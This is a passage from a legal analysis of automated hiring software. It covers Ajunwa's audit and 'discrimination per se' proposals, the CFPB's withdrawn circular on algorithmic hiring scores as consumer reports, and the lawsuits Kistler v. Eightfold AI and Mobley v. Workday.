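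Ajunwa wanted large employers to audit their own hiring outcomes regularly, much as banks audit themselves. To compare groups, auditors need to know which applicants belong to each. She proposed an electronic version of the "tear-off sheet", a page of demographic questions that employers removed from a paper application before anyone judged it. Applicants would have to answer the questions, and the system would hide the answers until the employer had made its decision. The system would also have to keep unsuccessful and unfinished applications for a fixed period. With those records, an auditor could do the calculation for all 400 applicants, including the woman who couldn't enter her hours.

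An outside auditor would check the software as well and promise to protect the vendor's trade secrets. An employer that passed periodic audits could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark in its job advertisements, modelled on the LEED certification for environmentally sound buildings. Ajunwa considered putting the EEOC in charge but worried about industry influence and changes of government. A private certifier has a different weakness, because it earns its money from the companies it certifies.

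Ajunwa wanted the law to require external audits, but she defended a private certifier partly by arguing that employers would deal with it voluntarily, and she did not resolve this conflict. If every employer had to pass, applicants could learn little from the certification mark about which employers were fairer. By January 2023 she was telling the EEOC that internal audits were not enough and that it should require external ones, either conducting them itself or certifying the auditors.

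In 2021 Ajunwa discussed a New York City bill that later became Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain automated tools audited and to publish statistics on outcomes by race and sex. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits that employers had made public under the law. Such an audit could show Laura that a tool passes fewer women than men, which her own file can't do, but it wouldn't reveal that the platform had misread her dates.

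Both kinds of information would still have to come from employers or vendors. In *Automated Governance*, Ajunwa (2023) proposed that the EEOC and the FTC use automated tools of their own to prevent discrimination in business decisions. She told the EEOC that it could offer such a tool to employers as an audit service or use it in investigations. A regulator could then look for a pattern of discrimination without waiting for a rejected applicant to suspect one.

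### Discrimination per se

Even with better records, a plaintiff still has to prove her case. Ajunwa therefore proposed adding a third type of claim under Title VII, "discrimination per se", to disparate treatment and disparate impact. An applicant would point to a hiring practice so egregious that the employer should have to prove it was not discriminatory. The retailer's demand for unlimited availability might qualify, since it excludes many people who care for children.

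She modelled the claim on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. In an 1889 Minnesota case, a drug-store clerk sold a customer poison without the warning label that state law required, and the customer died after taking it. The court had no serious doubt that the defendant was liable. Ajunwa reasoned that if the law required audits, a court could similarly infer an intent to discriminate when an employer willfully failed to audit and correct its software. The claim would also cover software an employer built for itself, where the FCRA is weakest.

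The proposal doesn't define what makes a practice egregious enough. Ajunwa wanted courts to decide that case by case, as they have with other doctrines, and she noted that the claim would guarantee a plaintiff only the chance to argue the case in court. But in her testimony she asked the EEOC to consider adding the new claim to Title VII. The EEOC enforces that statute but can't amend it, so this request has much the same flaw as asking the FTC for a right to sue.

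Discrimination per se would make an FCRA file more useful to applicants, although Ajunwa doesn't draw this connection. Laura couldn't prove a disparate impact from her own report, but it might reveal the feature she needed to challenge. Once she challenged it, the employer would have to produce the audit results.

### Fiduciary duties and bargaining over data

Ajunwa also argued that hiring platforms should owe applicants a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty like the one a doctor owes a patient. Jack Balkin, another law professor, had proposed such duties for companies that collect personal information, comparing them to doctors. Ajunwa thought this comparison was too favourable to hiring platforms, because applicants must hand over whatever data the platform demands and can't control how it presents them to the employer. In the LPE Project's *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment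 and the Tertius Bifrons*, she described the platform as a two-faced broker that appears to work for both sides while serving itself and the employer.

The FCRA requires an agency to take care that its information is accurate. A fiduciary would also have to avoid using that information against the applicant's interests, which is hard to reconcile with ranking people for a job. If 59 people apply for one position, the vendor can't act in the best interests of all of them. A narrower duty, such as a ban on selling applicants' data or reusing it without their consent, seems more workable to me.

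Unions could negotiate limits of that kind. In *An Auditing Imperative*, Ajunwa suggested that they bargain over which data hiring software may use, how employers may use it later, and who controls the resulting profiles. She was particularly worried about "algorithmic blackballing", in which a platform keeps a rejected applicant's profile and uses it to reject him again, or sells it to another employer. By then he may have gained a qualification or become a better communicator. Because the old profile could still be an accurate record of his first application, a right to correct errors would not necessarily help him.

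But unions usually bargain for people who already have jobs, as Ajunwa acknowledged, and applicants to non-union employers would gain nothing directly. Her plan also creates a conflict over data, because audits require employers to keep it while the risk of blackballing is a reason to delete it. She thought employers could resolve this by anonymising and aggregating the data. That works for group statistics, but a vendor that has anonymised Laura's application can no longer show her a file or correct it. The vendor would need to keep an identifiable copy until her dispute ended, which could be 73 days after she applied, or longer if she sued.

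### Video interviews that claim to read emotion

Ajunwa told the EEOC that automated video interviews with facial analysis and emotion detection should be banned, rather than audited or made subject to a correction procedure. She compared them to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. She argued that people of different cultures and sexes express emotion differently, and that software which scores speech can penalise an accent. A right to correct errors would not help Laura challenge a score for how trustworthy her face looked, because she has no document to dispute it with, as she does for her dates of employment at the hardware shop.

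Ajunwa probably overstated how common automated video interviews were. She said the share of organisations using them had risen from 60 per cent in 2018 to 86 per cent in 2020. The survey she cited for the second figure has "virtual interviews" in its title, a term that would include an ordinary video call with a manager. Her formal proposal was milder than a ban. She expected that applying the Uniform Guidelines would discourage employers from using facial analysis.

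Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to explain in advance how the AI works, obtain the applicant's consent, and delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Ajunwa praised the law as the first of its kind but criticised its undefined terms and lack of penalties. The law doesn't give applicants an express right to sue. The FCRA does, but it doesn't require anyone to explain how a score works.

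In 2019 the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC that HireVue's video assessments were unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied wrongdoing, but announced in 2020 that it would stop scoring facial expressions. In January 2021 HireVue published an outside audit, which covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom ones it built for particular employers. HireVue still scored what candidates said, and identified possible bias against different accents as something to investigate further.

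## Regulators and courts take up the question, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reached a conclusion close to Ajunwa's, though it did not cite her. Its circular *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) advised other enforcers of the FCRA that a score an employer gets from an outside company can be a consumer report. Ajunwa had addressed her own request to the FTC. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024) that the FTC did not join the circular.

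### The Bureau's reasoning

Much of the circular is about people who already have jobs. The Bureau described software that measures keystrokes, tracks driving habits or predicts which workers will quit or join a union. Because the Act covers promotion and retention as well as hiring, the Bureau asked the same two questions about all of these products: whether the employer uses the report for employment purposes, and whether the company that made the report assembled or evaluated information about people to produce it.

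The Bureau's answer to the second question went further than Ajunwa's. It wrote that a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Its example was a phone app that monitors drivers, whose developer sells driving scores to employers. The developer could qualify if it used data from a source other than the employer receiving the score, such as public sources or its other customers.

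Ajunwa had looked mainly at what a platform does to an application, while the Bureau looked at where the data comes from. Under the Bureau's approach, the case for covering Paycor's résumé parser is still weak, because the parser rearranges what the applicant sent. But a vendor that scores résumés with a model trained on other employers' applicants could be covered, even if it has no information about an applicant beyond her résumé. The Act gives this reading some support, since it refers to information on "consumers" and doesn't require the information to concern the person in the report. A vendor could reply that it gathered the training data to build a product, not "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports".

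The Bureau also addressed two objections that Ajunwa had not. It wrote that the exclusion for a company's own transactions or experiences does not cover a report containing algorithmic scores of this kind, although it didn't discuss *Sweet v. LinkedIn*. In an endnote, it argued that a vendor can furnish a report even when the employer runs the software under licence. FTC staff had advised in 1997 that the seller of a program for merging credit reports was not a consumer reporting agency. The Bureau considered that advice out of date because developers now maintain their software and license it as a continuing service. Maintenance alone seems a weak reason, since a company can maintain a spreadsheet program for years without evaluating anyone. The Bureau also argued that some software now does the evaluating itself, which is a better reason.

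The Bureau also addressed *Zabriskie*, the 2019 ruling that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It read the Ninth Circuit as relying on Congress's intention to exclude Fannie Mae and on Fannie Mae's purpose, which was to determine whether it could buy a loan. A hiring vendor, by contrast, has no special place in the statutory scheme. It also isn't deciding whether to hire the applicant itself, so it has little reason to produce a score except to give it to the employer.

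### The withdrawal of the circular and the data broker rule

The Bureau, under new leadership, rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw noted in its account of the later litigation. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so the decision was not a considered rejection of the argument about hiring scores.

Withdrawing the circular did not change the Act. The circular was a policy statement that imposed no legal requirements on companies and gave applicants no enforceable rights. Federal enforcement is now less likely, but applicants can still sue. A judge can still find the Bureau's reasoning persuasive, though a vendor can now answer that the Bureau no longer stands by it.

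The circular's withdrawal may affect damages most. An applicant must prove a willful violation to recover the statutory minimum, and the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not act willfully if it follows a mistaken but objectively reasonable reading of the Act. Published guidance can make a mistaken reading harder to defend. But the Court gave little weight in *Safeco* to an informal letter from FTC staff, and courts may not give much more to a non-binding circular that the agency has withdrawn.

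A binding regulation would have helped applicants more. In December 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule on data brokers that would have defined "assembling or evaluating" to include retaining information, assessing it, or altering its content. Ajunwa said Paycor turned résumés into standard profiles, which is close to altering their content, so the rule might have strengthened her weakest example. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

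### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

On 20 January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Their lawyers, from the firm Outten & Golden and the nonprofit Towards Justice, set out the theory in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. The complaint cites the CFPB's circular, which the Bureau issued while one of the lawyers, Seth Frotman, was its general counsel. It does not cite Ajunwa. It also cites the FTC blog post about Filiquarian whose title she had quoted, but that post was well known, so the citation does not show that the lawyers drew on her work.

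Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job managing technical programmes in responsible AI, and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold.

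According to the complaint, Eightfold combines several kinds of data:

- the applicant's résumé and application
- the employer's own personnel data
- material about the applicant from public sources, such as blogs, publications and conferences
- data on comparable employees at other companies
- Eightfold's inferences about the applicant's personality and future career

The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data and internet activity. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but can't yet prove it. Their firmer evidence is Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say confirms that the platform builds candidate profiles with professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub.

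The complaint concerns Eightfold's "Match Score", which runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and cites a post by an Eightfold engineer to explain how the company calculates it. A language model first compares the meaning of the résumé with that of the job description, so that it can recognise similar work under different job titles. The system then calculates more specific features, including overlapping skills, likely future job titles, the chance that the candidate would join such a company, and similarity to high-performing employees in the same job. This last feature resembles Unicru's old advice to "clone your best people". Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes combines the features into a prediction.

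The allegations against Eightfold support Ajunwa's argument better than the facts about Monster or Paycor did. Eightfold allegedly adds outside information to profiles, as Monster reserved the right to do, and also scores people. But much of the complaint rests on the company's marketing and policies, as Ajunwa's account of Monster did. A privacy policy that allows Eightfold to take data from GitHub doesn't show that GitHub data affected Kistler's score.

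The plaintiffs sued Eightfold, not PayPal or Microsoft. They claim that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting the employers to certify that they would tell applicants about the report, obtain permission and provide a copy before rejecting anyone. They also claim that Eightfold failed to notify employers of their duties, give them a summary of applicants' rights, or take reasonable steps to ensure that employers used the reports lawfully. This approach would hold the vendor responsible for the missing paperwork and avoids the bar on private suits over the notice required after a rejection. The plaintiffs do not separately claim that their scores were inaccurate, which would be hard to do without having seen them.

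The plaintiffs want damages, a declaration that Eightfold's practices are unlawful, and an injunction to stop them. They also sued under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which has similar rules, and under the state's unfair competition law.

### What a million applicants could recover

The complaint says only that each proposed class has more than 100 members, but it quotes Eightfold's claim to screen "millions" of candidates. For a hypothetical class of one million people, the FCRA's statutory damages for willful violations would be:

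- at $100 each, $100 million
- at $1,000 each, $1 billion

Punitive damages and legal fees would be extra. If the jury found Eightfold negligent but not willful, class members could still recover legal fees and any actual damages they could prove, but not statutory or punitive damages.

The lawyers rely partly on the circular to show willfulness, without mentioning that the Bureau had withdrawn it. The complaint gives dates for three job applications to PayPal and Microsoft in December 2025 and one in July 2025, all after the withdrawal. But both women had been applying through Eightfold for years before the withdrawal, and the class covers applicants as far back as the time limits allow.

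The California statute provides at least $10,000 to a person who sues individually, but that minimum does not apply to class actions. The complaint omits this exception when it quotes the provision.

### Is Eightfold only a software company?

Eightfold moved the case to federal court in San Francisco, arguing that Congress wrote the FCRA for "a materially different industry", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). By July it was asking the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's position that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. The company called the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem".

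Eightfold had already disputed the facts in public. It said it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. In a statement quoted in Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, it said its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

If that is right, Eightfold can use the reasoning in *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, where the court relied on members having supplied their own job histories. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raised the exclusion for transactions or experiences as a question for the court. But the statement doesn't fully answer the complaint. Data "provided by our customers" could include data that one employer supplied and Eightfold used to score another employer's applicants, which is the situation the Bureau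 had in mind. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs. Eightfold advertises the data it learns from as "aggregated, anonymized", so it could argue that the data is no longer information on consumers.

Jon Polenberg, a Florida trial lawyer who represents businesses, made the broader case for vendors in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026). He argued that the Act regulates whoever operates a reporting service, not whoever builds the tool. He wanted courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to a third party, and who controlled the system, including its inputs and how long it kept the results. In his view, an AI model produces an output only because someone activates it, and the developer doesn't choose the applicant, start the evaluation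 or control what the employer does with the result.

Polenberg's questions are good, but his account of how the software works isn't enough to show that the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't apply. A credit bureau is a consumer reporting agency even though its computer produces a report only when a lender asks for one, and even though it doesn't choose the borrower or make the loan. His comparison with database software is also incomplete, because a database that stores a résumé doesn't rate the person who wrote it.

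Whether Eightfold or the employer controls the evaluation is a closer question. In a passage the plaintiffs quote, Eightfold describes the Match Score as measuring a candidate against job requirements set by the "calibration of the job position". If each employer sets that calibration and the software uses only that employer's data, Polenberg has a strong argument that the employer is evaluating its own applicants. But the plaintiffs say that applications pass through Eightfold's website, and that Eightfold combines data from many sources and uses its own model to turn them into a score. Ajunwa had also relied on control but reached the opposite conclusion from Polenberg's, because she thought the platform's designers determined most of what an employer saw.

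Whether Eightfold sells individual reports also matters little, because the Act requires an agency to work for fees, and an employer that pays for a platform is paying for its scores. The plaintiffs will have a harder time proving what data went into those scores. Polenberg acknowledged that marketing materials aren't sworn evidence of how the platform operates for every customer, and the same caution applies to the marketing quoted in the complaint.

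*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the court had still not accepted or rejected the consumer reporting theory.

### Whether applicants have been injured

Even if Eightfold is an agency, a federal court can hear the case only if the plaintiffs have standing, which requires a concrete injury. That requirement was at issue in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), where a profile wrongly described Thomas Robins as married, affluent and employed, with a graduate degree. He was out of work and feared that employers would think him overqualified. The Supreme Court gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that causes no concrete harm, but left the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Robins's injury was concrete. The Ninth Circuit found in 2017 that it was, so Ajunwa's 2020 footnote credited that conclusion to the wrong court.

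The Supreme Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked the credit files of those who matched. The class had 8,185 members, and TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The Court held that those 1,853 had standing to sue over TransUnion's careless procedures, because sending a misleading report to someone else resembles defamation. The other 6,332 lacked standing because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts. The Court also rejected nearly all the claims about badly formatted disclosures, because only Sergio Ramirez had shown that the formatting harmed him.

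Applicants scored by Eightfold are in a stronger position than the 6,332 in one respect, because their scores allegedly reached employers. But the comparison with defamation depends on the information being false or misleading, and neither Kistler nor Bhaumik identifies a mistake in her score. They allege that Eightfold denied them the chance to look for one. A judge might accept that as an injury, particularly since both women were rejected, or might treat it as a paperwork violation that caused no concrete injury. If only one in ten of the hypothetical million could show a concrete injury, statutory damages would fall to between $10 million and $100 million.

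Eightfold has a reason not to press this point too hard: it moved the case from state court, so a finding that the plaintiffs lack standing would send the case back there rather than end it. The plaintiffs would still have difficulty in California's courts, because in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022) a state appeals court refused to let a job applicant sue under the FCRA over a defective disclosure form without a concrete injury.

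### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley used discrimination law instead to try to hold a vendor responsible. In 2023 he sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging bias based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed, as Karasik, Maatman and Schaller reported in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other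 applicants over 40.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, but granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs adequately connected their claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and operates its screening tools there. Mills adds that the law could therefore apply to screening for jobs in other states. None of these rulings decided whether Workday had discriminated.

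"Agent" in *Mobley* and "agency" in the FCRA mean different things, so a ruling against Workday would not make Eightfold a consumer reporting agency. Some of the same facts matter in both cases. If employers let a vendor's software reject candidates, it is harder for the vendor to say that the employer did all the evaluating. But Mobley must eventually prove discrimination, usually by comparing how different groups fared, whereas Kistler could win without showing that Eightfold's scores were biased.

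That difference became more important in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's guidelines on enforcing disparate impact conflicted with Title VII. Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September that the doctrine remained valid. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but they may get less help from federal regulators in gathering evidence.
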